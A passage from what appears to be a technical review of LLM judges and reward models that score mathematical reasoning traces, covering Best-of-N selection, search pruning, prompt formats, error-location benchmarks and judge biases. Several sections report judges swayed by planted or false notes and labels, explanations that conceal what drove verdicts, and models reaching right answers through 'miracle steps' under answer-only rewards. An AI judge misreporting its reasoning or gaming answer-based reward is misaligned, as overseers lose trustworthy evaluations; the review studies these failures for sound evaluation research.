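| Medium | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Trace 2 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Trace 2 |

The correlation between score and true quality is 0.92 across all six traces but −1 within each problem, so Best-of-2 picks the worse trace every time.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured a milder version of this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Landesberg then calculated the share of the possible gain that the judge achieved:

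$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's choice} - \text{random choice}}{\text{best choice} - \text{random choice}},$$

where each term is an average reference score. It came to 21.0%. The judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, when a random choice would manage about 25%.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt's candidates, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the original four apart.

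Ties caused part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores, and 67% of pairs of responses tied. In a subset of 500 prompts, at least two responses tied for the top score on 99% of prompts. Averaging five scores per response cut this to 29% but raised accuracy by only three points. For pairs, asking the judge to compare the responses directly raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. However, in small tests that compared every pairing of four responses, direct comparison did worse than separate scores, at 12.3% against 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini and 68.6% against 79.8% for GPT-5. GPT-5's recovery from separate scores was 21.0% in the main study but 79.8% in this 40-prompt test, so none of these percentages should be treated as a fixed property of the judge.

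The pattern held for all five judges in a further test, though its size varied. GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, with a recovery of 69.4%. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.3-70B were 0.31, 0.23 and 18.6%. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, but Landesberg found a similar result on 512 mathematics problems whose answers were either right or wrong. On these problems, the correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems, and recovery was 30%. The two correlations were closer because most of the variation in correctness was between answers to the same problem.

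Iyengar found a smaller gap in software repair. A correct patch outscored an incorrect one 79% of the time across all tasks, but 75% of the time when both patches came from the same task. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help if it keeps them in the same order, because Best-of-N still chooses the same trace, even when the overall correlation improves. Tests of a scorer meant for Best-of-N should therefore use several similar traces per problem and report recovery alongside the correlation.

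### Search that prunes with a scorer

A scorer's mistakes can do more damage in verifier-guided search, which generates several possible next steps, scores the resulting partial solutions, keeps the best few and repeats. When the scores are good, the generator doesn't waste samples on hopeless partial solutions. But if the scorer underrates a promising one, the search discards it along with every solution that could have followed from it.

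*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared verifier-guided search with plain repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. Some searches used a model that forecasts the final outcome, and others used a process reward model (PRM). Both kinds beat repeated sampling with few samples but fell behind somewhere between 4 and 16. Generating more candidate steps didn't help and sometimes made results worse. The shortfall was larger on hard problems and on problems unlike the training data, where search would be most useful. The paper attributes the shortfall to imperfect scorers that misrank partial solutions and prune valid ones.

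Small pruning errors add up over a long solution. Suppose a search has a 3% chance at each of ten steps of discarding every partial solution that could still succeed. It then loses them all on about 26% of problems (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Repeated sampling never prunes, so each new trace is another independent chance to reach the right answer.

The comparison measured pass@N, so it shows that pruning can remove right answers from the pool, but not that repeated sampling gives better final answers. Getting a final answer still requires choosing one of the sampled traces, and if a scorer makes that choice, its false acceptances again cap accuracy.

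## How does an LLM judge grade a whole solution?

How an LLM judge grades depends on what its prompt contains and what output the prompt requests. Five formats are common:

| Format | The judge receives | The judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | The problem and one trace | A yes or no, or a number |
| Comparison | The problem and two traces | A preference, or a number for each trace |
| Grading against a reference | The problem, a trace and a known answer or solution | A verdict or an error location |
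| Grading against a rubric | The problem, a trace and a list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion |
| First-error location | The problem and a trace in numbered paragraphs | The number of the earliest wrong paragraph, or a code for "none" |

### Scores, comparisons, references and rubrics

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Process Evaluators*, used a typical single-score prompt. It contains the problem, the whole trace and an instruction to decide whether the solution is correct without trying to solve the problem. The judge finishes with 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Those digits alone would leave many traces tied, so the final score comes from the model's logits, the raw values from which it calculates the probability of each possible next token. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the logits for the two digits, the score is

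$$s = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_0}+e^{\ell_1}}.$$

With $\ell_1 = 4$ and $\ell_0 = 1$, for example, the trace scores 0.95.

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge a question and two answers to compare. The judge reasons first and then scores each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The answer with the higher score wins. The prompt also tells the judge to ignore the answers' order, length and style, but judges don't always do so.

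Giving a judge the reference answer can make its grading better or worse. *OPV* (Wu, Kong et al., 2025) tested the same judges with and without one. On the paper's own benchmark, OPV-Bench, the reference answer raised DeepSeek-R1-0528's F1 for locating errors from 64.7 to 71.2. On ProcessBench, it lowered the same model's F1 from 79.3 to 77.7 and that of a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, from 73.6 to 60.8. Perhaps some judges compare the final answers and then read the steps less carefully. A reference answer of 45 would not help a judge expose trace A. A full reference solution is more useful, especially when the judge can't work out the intermediate results. *ExComm* (2026), a paper on tool-using agents, notes that without a full solution, a judge may lack the results of web searches and misjudge the steps that depend on them.

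A rubric divides the judge's verdict into smaller ones. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had GPT-5 write criteria for each problem by contrasting right and wrong solutions to it. The judge marks each criterion as met or not and gives the relevant step number. Criteria for good practice share a total of 0.8 points, those for optional extras share 1.0, and those for known pitfalls share a penalty of 1.0. Suppose the tank problem had two pitfalls, miscalculating a quarter of 60 and subtracting incorrectly. Trace A would lose half a point on each of its two steps, while trace B would lose half a point only on step 1. The scores would therefore distinguish the two traces and show where each went wrong, if the rubric listed the right pitfalls.

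### The first-error prompt

Zheng and colleagues wrote the standard prompt for locating the first error in a solution. It first explains that a math problem and a solution follow, with the solution split into paragraphs numbered from 0. The problem and all the paragraphs come next, with each paragraph between its own numbered tags. The instructions at the end tell the judge to critique the solution paragraph by paragraph and, "once you identify an error in a paragraph", to return the number of the paragraph with the earliest error, or −1 if there is no error. The judge puts the number in a box so that a program can find it.

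The judge in effect has to stop its report at the first error, but the prompt contains every paragraph, so it processes the whole trace, including the final answer, before it writes anything. Its verdict on paragraph 0 can therefore depend on paragraph 7. It also doesn't have to check the paragraphs in order, and may work backwards from a strange result near the end.

In this format, the two steps of trace A become paragraphs 0 and 1. The correct output is 0. An output of 1 would point to a real error but count as a miss.

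With the single-score prompt, the judge sees the same text and must decide whether the solution is correct. The right verdict is less clear because the prompt doesn't specify how to grade a right answer reached through wrong steps. A strict judge returns 0, which now means "incorrect", while a judge that checks only whether the tank needs 45 litres returns 1. A 1 is more useful for picking a right answer with Best-of-N, and a 0 is more useful for choosing training data.

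Even the step numbering can cause mistakes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) had judges count from 1 and converted their answers afterwards. *ExComm* also asks whether later steps recover from the error. In trace B they clearly do. Trace A is harder to classify because it ends on the right number but never corrects the quarter.

### Choosing among N traces

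For Best-of-N, a judge can score each trace once, or score it several times and average the results, which breaks some ties. It can also run a knockout, where it compares traces in pairs and the winners advance. Each comparison eliminates one trace, so a knockout takes N − 1 comparisons. The table gives the number of judge calls, and its last row assumes ten steps per trace.

| Method | Calls | With N = 8 |
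|---|---|---|
| One score per trace | N | 8 |
| Average of five scores per trace | 5N | 40 |
| Knockout | N − 1 | 7 |
| Knockout, each pair in both orders | 2(N − 1) | 14 |
| Every pair once | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 |
| Every step, plus the whole trace | 11N | 88 |

A knockout takes few comparisons, but one wrong comparison can eliminate the best trace. Suppose only one of eight traces is right and the judge prefers it 80% of the time. It must win three matches, so its probability of winning the knockout is 0.8³, or 51%. With 64 traces it must win six, and the probability falls to 26%. If a judge prefers the first trace to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, the winner also depends on which two are compared first.

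The number of calls is only a rough guide to how much computation judging takes. A call that compares two traces has to process both. Judging a ten-step trace one step at a time, with the earlier steps included each time, means processing 55 steps instead of ten. The judge's output also adds computation. Kim and colleagues estimate computation as the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that estimate, a 7-billion-parameter judge that writes 3,000 tokens adds 30% to the computation a 70-billion-parameter generator uses to write a 1,000-token trace.

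### Judges that reason before the verdict

A judge can give its verdict immediately. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark with rubrics that require professional knowledge, tests GPT-4.1 and other models with a single output token per task. A reasoning judge first writes out its checks, often at length, and can redo a calculation or revise its assessment before giving a verdict.

Chen and colleagues trained judges to do this with reinforcement learning. A judge received the largest reward, 2 points, for ranking two answers in the same order as the reference label, and lost 1.5 points for the wrong order. It received smaller rewards for matching the exact scores, separating the answers clearly and following the output format. On PandaLM, a test of chat answers with human labels, their 7-billion-parameter judge had an F1 of 75.1, compared with 68.0 for a model of the same size that learned by imitating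 example judgments. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, had a lower F1 than their judge, 72.5, but agreed with the human labels slightly more often (78.7% against 78.3%).

Longer reasoning alone did not improve the judge. When Chen and colleagues added a small reward for reasoning longer than 120 tokens, F1 fell to 71.3. PandaLM tests preferences between chat answers, so these results don't show how well the judge would check a derivation.

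### Judging each step and the whole

Kim and colleagues tested reasoning judges on mathematics and code without training them. They used the single-score prompt for the whole trace and a second prompt for judging one paragraph at a time. The second prompt includes only the problem, the earlier paragraphs and the current one. In it, they told the judge to consider whether the paragraph is logically correct and to ignore whether it is useful or likely to lead to the right answer.

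They first compared this step-by-step method with the standard first-error prompt on ProcessBench. The numbers are average F1 scores:

| Judge | Whole solution, one verdict | Whole solution, majority of eight | Each step, one verdict | Each step, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |

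The fairest comparison is between the two middle columns of scores. A ProcessBench trace has 7.56 steps on average, so judging each step once takes about as many calls as judging the whole solution eight times. Step-by-step judging scores almost 4 points higher for the first two models but only 0.8 higher for the third. On the GSM8K part, the third model did better when it judged the whole solution, even with a single verdict (83.9 against 80.3). The step prompt also hides the later paragraphs, so the gains could come from closer attention to each step, from hiding what follows, or both.

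For Best-of-N, they scored traces from three generators on seven benchmarks, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. Each trace's score was the simple average of its scores from the whole-solution prompt and the step prompt. To combine the step scores into one number, they averaged their logits, or log-odds, and converted the result back to a probability. Under this rule, a trace can still score high with one doubtful step. Trace E from the earlier example, with step scores of 0.40, 0.90 and 0.99, would get 0.89. The rule worked better than taking the minimum step score for reasoning judges but worse for trained PRMs. With Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM, it cut accuracy from 48.2% to 43.8%.

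A single sample was right 38.2% of the time on average. Best-of-8 accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| What the judge does | 7-billion-parameter judge | 32-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for the first error in the whole solution | 45.6 | 48.1 |
| Judges each step separately | 48.3 | 50.3 |
| Judges the whole solution as right or wrong | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| Judges each step and the whole | 50.1 | 52.0 |

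Trained PRMs reached 45.8% with 7 billion parameters and 48.2% with 72 billion. Kim and colleagues also report that reasoning judges with eight traces beat ORMs and PRMs with 64, by 4.3% to 6.6%, using comparable compute. This is good evidence for using more compute on judging and less on sampling. The evidence for combining the two prompts is weaker. For the larger judge, the combination scored only about a point higher than the whole-solution prompt, which uses less compute.

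The two prompts lead to different mistakes. Whole-solution judging finds more of the right answers, but it gives many traces almost identical scores near 1, including some that are wrong. Step judging is stricter, so a high score is more reliable, but many right answers score low. The step scores are therefore mainly useful for breaking ties, and giving them more than half the weight reduced accuracy. Judging the steps of only those traces with a whole-solution score above 0.99 takes less compute and did almost as well as the full combination.

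To see why step judging was so strict, Kim and colleagues examined 90 solutions with right answers in which the 7-billion-parameter judge had flagged a step. In 44.4% of them, the first flagged step contained an error. The rest were false alarms. Some of those steps contained correct reasoning, others only restated the problem or stated a plan, and others made no sense because a bad split had cut them in two. In 8.9% of the 90 cases, the solution later corrected the error explicitly, as trace B does, but the judge's prompt stopped at the flagged step and so left out the correction.

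A model can also judge its own solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 50% of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME with one sample and 73.3% when it chose among eight of its own solutions, a gain of seven problems. Perfect selection would have reached 83.3%. On AMC 2023, an easier competition, the gain was only 2.5 percentage points.

The model's private reasoning was long and full of false starts, so the step judge worked from the short summary that the model writes afterwards. Wu and colleagues use a similar method, in which another model first rewrites a long chain of reasoning as a direct solution and the judge then looks for the first error in the rewrite. The rewrite is easier to judge, but by design it leaves out assumptions that the generator later rejected. A summary of trace B would probably start with "a quarter of 60 is 15" and omit the slip.

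### How well judges locate errors

In the original ProcessBench tests, GPT-4o averaged an F1 of 61.9 over the four problem sets. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, averaged 87.9. Small models did badly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, averaged 5.1, mostly because it reported errors in nearly every solution.

Even a weak judge can do better than guessing, though. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* calculates that choosing a step by position alone would be right in about 19% to 23% of faulty traces. Qwen2.5-7B reached 52% on GSM8K and 33% on Omni-MATH.

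By late 2025, the benchmark had become much less informative about strong models. Wu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Max-Preview and DeepSeek-R1-0528 without reference answers, taking the majority of eight verdicts. All three had F1 scores of 93 to 94 when they only had to decide whether a solution contained an error. When they had to identify the exact step with the error, they scored 80.3, 79.9 and 79.3. Counting a neighbouring step as correct raised these scores to about 86.

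Those scores can't be compared directly with o1-mini's 87.9 because Wu and colleagues calculate F1 differently, from precision and recall on the correct solutions. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scores 78.3 by the benchmark's own measure and 73.2 by theirs.

Some of the remaining misses may come from disagreement about where a mistake begins. The first three annotators all chose the same step in only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH traces, so a perfect score may not be possible or meaningful.

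Results from 2026 are limited. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) compares models on ProcessBench. o1-mini still has the highest average, but the only other proprietary model in the comparison is GPT-4o. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* reports results for a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, but only on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. DeepSeek-V3.2 found the first error in 80.7% of faulty traces and passed 79.3% of fault-free ones, for an F1 of about 80. o1-mini's F1 on the same problems was 93.2, so a newer model is not necessarily a better judge. DeepSeek-V3.2 did far worse on medical reasoning with deliberately inserted errors, where it located 44.9% of the errors and passed only 33.3% of the fault-free traces.

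More recent proprietary models appear in tests of agents, where a trace records actions as well as reasoning. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 picked the right step in 45.2% of failures, about 29 points more than a baseline that used only position. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 42.1% with the whole trace in one prompt and 38.9% going step by step, a difference that could be due to chance. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) also includes recent models, such as GPT-5.2, but it reports plain accuracy across faulty and fault-free traces together, so its scores can't be compared with ProcessBench's F1.

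ProcessBench can still separate weak judges from strong ones, but the strong ones now score too close together to guide a choice between them. Harder material spreads their scores a little more and leaves far more room for improvement. On OPV-Bench, which includes proofs and solutions from newer reasoning models, the three judges that had scored about 80 for exact location scored between 64.1 and 67.3.

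## What sways a judge besides the quality of the reasoning?

A judge can do well on a benchmark and still change its verdict because of something irrelevant, such as which trace comes first. The standard test changes one irrelevant feature, keeps the traces the same and counts how often the verdict changes. To test for the effect of order, an experimenter shows the judge trace A and then trace B, and repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If the judge picks the first trace both times, it has chosen A once and B once, so its verdict changed with the order.

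Some verdicts would change anyway, because a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, allowed for this by judging each item three times with the irrelevant text and three times without it, then comparing the majority verdicts. The size of the measured effect also depends on the measure used. A *flip rate* counts every changed verdict, while a *net shift* counts only the overall movement towards one feature, so changes in opposite directions cancel. If a judge picks the first of two answers in 60 of 100 pairs when that answer has a flattering label, and in 45 when the other answer has it, the net shift is 15 points, but more than 15 verdicts may have changed.

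A trace's final answer and later steps can also sway a judge, but this simple test doesn't suit them because they carry information about the solution.

### Order and length

The order of traces matters only when a judge compares them, as in a knockout. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) reversed the order of answers in LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs meant to be hard for judges. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, changed its verdict on 32.0% of the pairs. Four releases of MiniMax M2, a stronger model, changed theirs on 11.7% to 14.7%. Across all eight judges, the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often (correlation −0.957).

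LLMBar tests how well answers follow instructions, so its flip rates may not carry over to derivations. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-4B on the reasoning items of RewardBench, a general test for reward models. When the model answered immediately, it gave the same verdict in both answer orders only 76.4% of the time. A flip does more harm when only one answer is right than when the two are nearly equal.

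Length can influence single scores as well as comparisons. When Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers, they measured a length bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a length test on 500 GSM8K items. Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b chose the correct solution 94.0% and 95.0% of the time, but Gemma 4 26B did so only 76.4% of the time. In a second test, also on school mathematics, the wrong solutions had equations, step headings and labels, while the right ones were in plain text. The three judges scored 97.6%, 95.2% and 91.2%. The judges would probably have made some of the errors in both tests even without the differences in length or formatting.

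### Labels, earlier scores and suggested verdicts

Text around the answer can also sway a judge. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added invented labels below pairs of answers and then swapped them. They tested six judges, all fairly old models, on 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories. Labelling one explanation as written in 2025 and the other in 1950 shifted GPT-4o's choices by a net 30 points towards the "new" one. The claimed author mattered less on the same questions, with shifts of 6 points towards a human over a language model and 18 points towards an expert over an unknown source. Labels for gender and ethnicity had little consistent effect.

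Considering an explanation's date may be reasonable for factual questions, since old explanations can be out of date, but the date doesn't affect whether a derivation is valid.

An earlier score in the prompt can also change the new one. Judges can easily see earlier scores when one judge's output is passed to another, or when a model revises an answer over several rounds. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a random previous score below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, which cut the share of texts that passed by 22 and 14 percentage points, respectively.

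On one creative-writing task, the average score GPT-4.1 gave fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when it was also shown an earlier score and the attempt number. Psychologists call this kind of effect anchoring, but the result doesn't quite fit the name, which suggests that the new score moves towards the old one. The first digit nearly always changed from 5 to 4, and it made almost no difference to that digit whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The attempt number may also have contributed, because the experiment never added the earlier score alone.

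The same thing can happen with right-or-wrong decisions. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 messages that another model had already classified, and used human labels to identify errors. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the other model's errors when it didn't see that model's labels, but only 11.3% when it did.

Telling a judge someone else's verdict can sway it even more directly. Brown and colleagues tested judges that could read the full record of an agent's work, run code, query databases and inspect files. They added a sentence falsely claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the one the judge had given without it. This overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%.

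In 67% to 75% of their harmful verdict changes, the two Claude judges in the study reached the right conclusion in their own words and then deferred to the note. They also changed their verdicts more often when they investigated for longer, though this may be because harder cases take longer. Smaller open-weight models more often stopped checking early or invented evidence. On four of the five sets of tasks, a note claiming failure did more damage than one claiming success.

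Text written to deceive a judge can also change the verdict, according to several studies reviewed in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026).

### A judge's own answers

Judges often prefer their own answers, but this alone is little proof of bias, because a good model's answers are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses problems with known answers to separate the two explanations. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong and another model's was right, which looks like strong favouritism.

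There is another explanation. A judge that got a problem wrong probably finds that problem hard, and it may fail to recognise the right answer whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem. They define self-preference as the difference

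$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{judge picks its own wrong answer}) - \Pr(\text{judge picks another model's wrong answer}),$$

where the competing right answer is the same in both cases. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers on MATH-500 an average probability of 54.1%, which was only 20.0 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Of the 11 judges tested on MATH-500, only this one and Qwen2.5-32B had a statistically significant preference for their own work, on 20 and 24 cases. Across all the datasets, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. It did not remove the effect everywhere, and seven of the same 11 judges still had a significant preference on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

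Self-preference should matter less in Best-of-N than in a contest between models. All N traces come from one generator, so a judge that favours that generator's writing will tend to favour every candidate. A judge may also accept wrong answers to problems it can't solve itself, which is a more serious problem.

### Scoring without the question

Trained scorers can also respond to something other than whether a trace solves the problem. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed parts of the scorers' usual input and ran Best-of-N with the resulting scores. The table shows average accuracy in percent over four mathematics benchmarks. The Skywork PRM scored traces from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the two Llama scorers scored traces from a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model.

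| What the scorer receives | Skywork PRM, N = 16 | Llama PRM, N = 8 | Llama ORM, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a single sample, no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| The question and the whole trace | 66.5 | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| The whole trace without the question | 66.1 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| The question and the second half of the steps | 65.5 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| The question and the first half of the steps | 64.6 | 29.7 | 32.6 |
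| The whole trace with a different question | 65.4 | 23.2 | 24.0 |

Removing the question reduced the Skywork PRM's gain from selection by only 0.4 points, while removing the second half of the steps reduced it by 1.9 points, nearly the entire gain. In a test, its scores also changed least when the question was missing and most when only the final answer remained.

A scorer can grade a solution without knowing the problem because the solution usually repeats most of it. In the tank example, "a quarter of 60" shows the size of the tank and how full it is, but not whether the problem is to find the water already in the tank or the water someone must add. Without the question, a scorer can't tell that a tidy calculation ending at 15 litres answers the wrong one.

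Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly measure whether a solution is consistent, and do little to check that it follows from the problem. The table supports the first part better than the second. Replacing the question with a different one pushed both Llama scorers below the accuracy of a single sample, so they clearly use the question when given one. The Llama ORM also lost as much accuracy when the question was missing as when the first half of the solution was. Removing the second half also removes the final answer, so some loss of accuracy is expected. Still, a solution based on a misreading of the problem could plausibly get an undeserved high score if the rest of its reasoning is consistent.

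### Judges' written reasons

Judges' explanations often don't reveal these influences. Marioriyad and colleagues counted how often the explanations mentioned the label they had added. For every judge, 2% or less of the explanations mentioned labels about the source. On factual questions, explanations from four of the six judges never mentioned the date. One of those four was GPT-4o, which had shifted by 30 points.

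The other two, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their explanations, and their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Qwen3-235B also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual answers, but its verdicts hardly moved. So a judge's explanation doesn't reliably show which labels affected its verdict.

Tapwal and colleagues gave five small judges two paraphrases of the same summary with different labels, and the judges' explanations changed substantially even when their verdicts stayed the same. An explanation is therefore weak evidence of what caused a verdict, and swapping the label is a much better test. A judge's longer written reasoning can be more useful. When Brown and colleagues' Claude judges stated the right conclusion and then reversed it, the contradiction was visible in that reasoning.

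### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to leave names, dates and earlier scores out of the prompt. The order of the traces can still sway the judge, since one has to come first, so the usual solution is to judge each pair in both orders. Chen and colleagues keep the verdict if the two runs agree, call a tie if they pick different winners, and take the clear verdict if only one run gives a tie. With the MiniMax flip rates, this would leave up to one pair in seven tied, and a knockout would need another way to choose between the tied traces. Judging in both orders doesn't help with length, because a long trace is long in either position.

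**Reasoning before the verdict** helped a good deal in Jayarao and colleagues' experiments. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B kept the same verdict on reasoning items, in percent:

| Irrelevant change | Immediate verdict | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the order | 76.4 | 96.4 |
| Claiming that 90% of people prefer one answer | 84.5 | 95.5 |
| Naming the supposed author | 86.5 | 96.6 |
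| Making the worse answer longer | 88.3 | 95.1 |

Accuracy on these items rose from 77.1% to 96.1%, using about two and a half times the computation. The two improvements are related, since a judge that works out which answer is right relies less on other clues. But the study covered only small models, with at most 4 billion parameters.

Other results are less encouraging. When Kapetanovic and colleagues made GPT-4.1 reason through each criterion on one summarisation task, the effect of the earlier score grew from −0.43 to −0.63. Chen and colleagues reported that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but the benefit was inconsistent under Roytburg and colleagues' control, and Qwen models seemed to favour their own outputs more. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which stronger reasoning models had larger biases. Reasoning probably helps most when the judge can decide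 by checking the mathematics, and less when the irrelevant text looks like evidence.

How the judge reasons also affects how much padding sways it. Tapwal and colleagues padded one of two summaries and measured how far the verdicts shifted towards it. The shift was 4 to 11 points when the judge gave a direct verdict, 9 to 14 when it went through a list of criteria, and 0 to 2 when it first had to quote its evidence without giving a score and then score from those notes alone.

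**Several votes** help little when judges make the same mistakes, as the judges in Iyengar's analysis often did. If three judges are each right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. For $p = 0.8$ that is 89.6%. Yang and colleagues model shared errors by letting the chance of a correct vote, $q$, vary from item to item:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1,$$

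where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judges' errors. With $\rho = 0.7$, three votes raise accuracy from 80% to only 80.5%.

That value is realistic, since repeated votes from the same MiniMax model on LLMBar had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, and those from Qwen3 models 0.94 to 0.97. Going from one vote to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing different models also improved accuracy less than it would have if their errors were independent. Jayarao and colleagues found a similarly small gain on reasoning items, where three votes from Qwen3-4B used more compute than reasoning first and added only 0.7 points. Voting can average out random variation, but if a label biases every vote in the same direction, voting can't correct it.

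**Warnings and self-correction** rely on the judge to counter its own bias. Yin and colleagues either warned the judge about a particular bias beforehand or had it review its first verdict for that bias and decide again. Across three judges and seven biases, self-correction improved the results in 20 of 21 cases. The exception was order bias with gpt-oss-120b, where consistency fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. For length bias, self-correction raised Gemma's accuracy from 76.4% to 91.6%, while a warning lowered it slightly.

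Warnings worked better against false authority, such as invented citations. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time without help, 84.4% with self-correction and 90.6% with a warning. When it reviewed its own verdicts, it often identified a citation as fake and the claim as false, but still described its verdict as unbiased.

These gains may be somewhat overstated. The tests of authority, confidence and formatting always put the attractive feature on the wrong answer, so a judge could improve simply by distrusting that feature. Brown and colleagues measured the downside of that kind of distrust. A one-line warning cut the share of correct verdicts that a false note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that a true note corrected from 30% to 12%. Tests of such remedies should include cases where the suggestion is right.

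## Does a correct final answer hide faulty reasoning?

Trace A reaches the right answer, 45 litres, through two false steps. Traces like it are rare on easy problems and common on hard ones.

### How common such traces are

Zhang and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, picked some with right answers at random and checked their steps by hand. ProcessBench gives a second estimate, since half of its solutions have right answers and the annotators marked the errors in them. The table shows the share of right answers with at least one wrong step, in percent:

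| Problem set | Zhang and colleagues, one generator | ProcessBench, twelve generators |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| MATH | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.4 | 32.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 43.4 | 51.8 |

The ProcessBench shares are approximate because the benchmark leaves out solutions the experts could not agree on. Still, the shares in both columns rise steeply with difficulty.

Other estimates depend heavily on what counts as a flaw. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its average on GSM8K is 55%, about ten times the hand-checked figure. The two figures come from different models and different methods. The paper counts reasoning as flawed when it scores below 0.8 on the paper's own reasoning measure, so a different cut-off would change the share.

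In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a supplied text, 49.5% of the traces with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reach the right answer. (This doesn't mean that half of all right answers come from faulty traces.) In some of these traces, the model falls back on a memorised fact that happens to be right. In others, it corrects itself, as in trace B, and few people would object to the result.

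In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified the reasoning flaws in solutions that reached the right answer. The solutions came from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained with rewards for the final answer only.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked conditions | Dividing by *x* without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
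| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for all *n* | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing down the right value after a confused derivation | 21 |
| Unproved assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Errors that cannot affect the answer | Finding *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the problem asks for the absolute value | 15 |

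Trace A is one of the coincidences. The miracle steps are more worrying, because the written reasoning may have had little to do with the answer. Mang and colleagues tested this by making the model answer without reasoning and collecting 64 likely answers per problem. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. They suspect the model had memorised some answers from its training data, though they describe the link between memorisation and miracle steps as a correlation.

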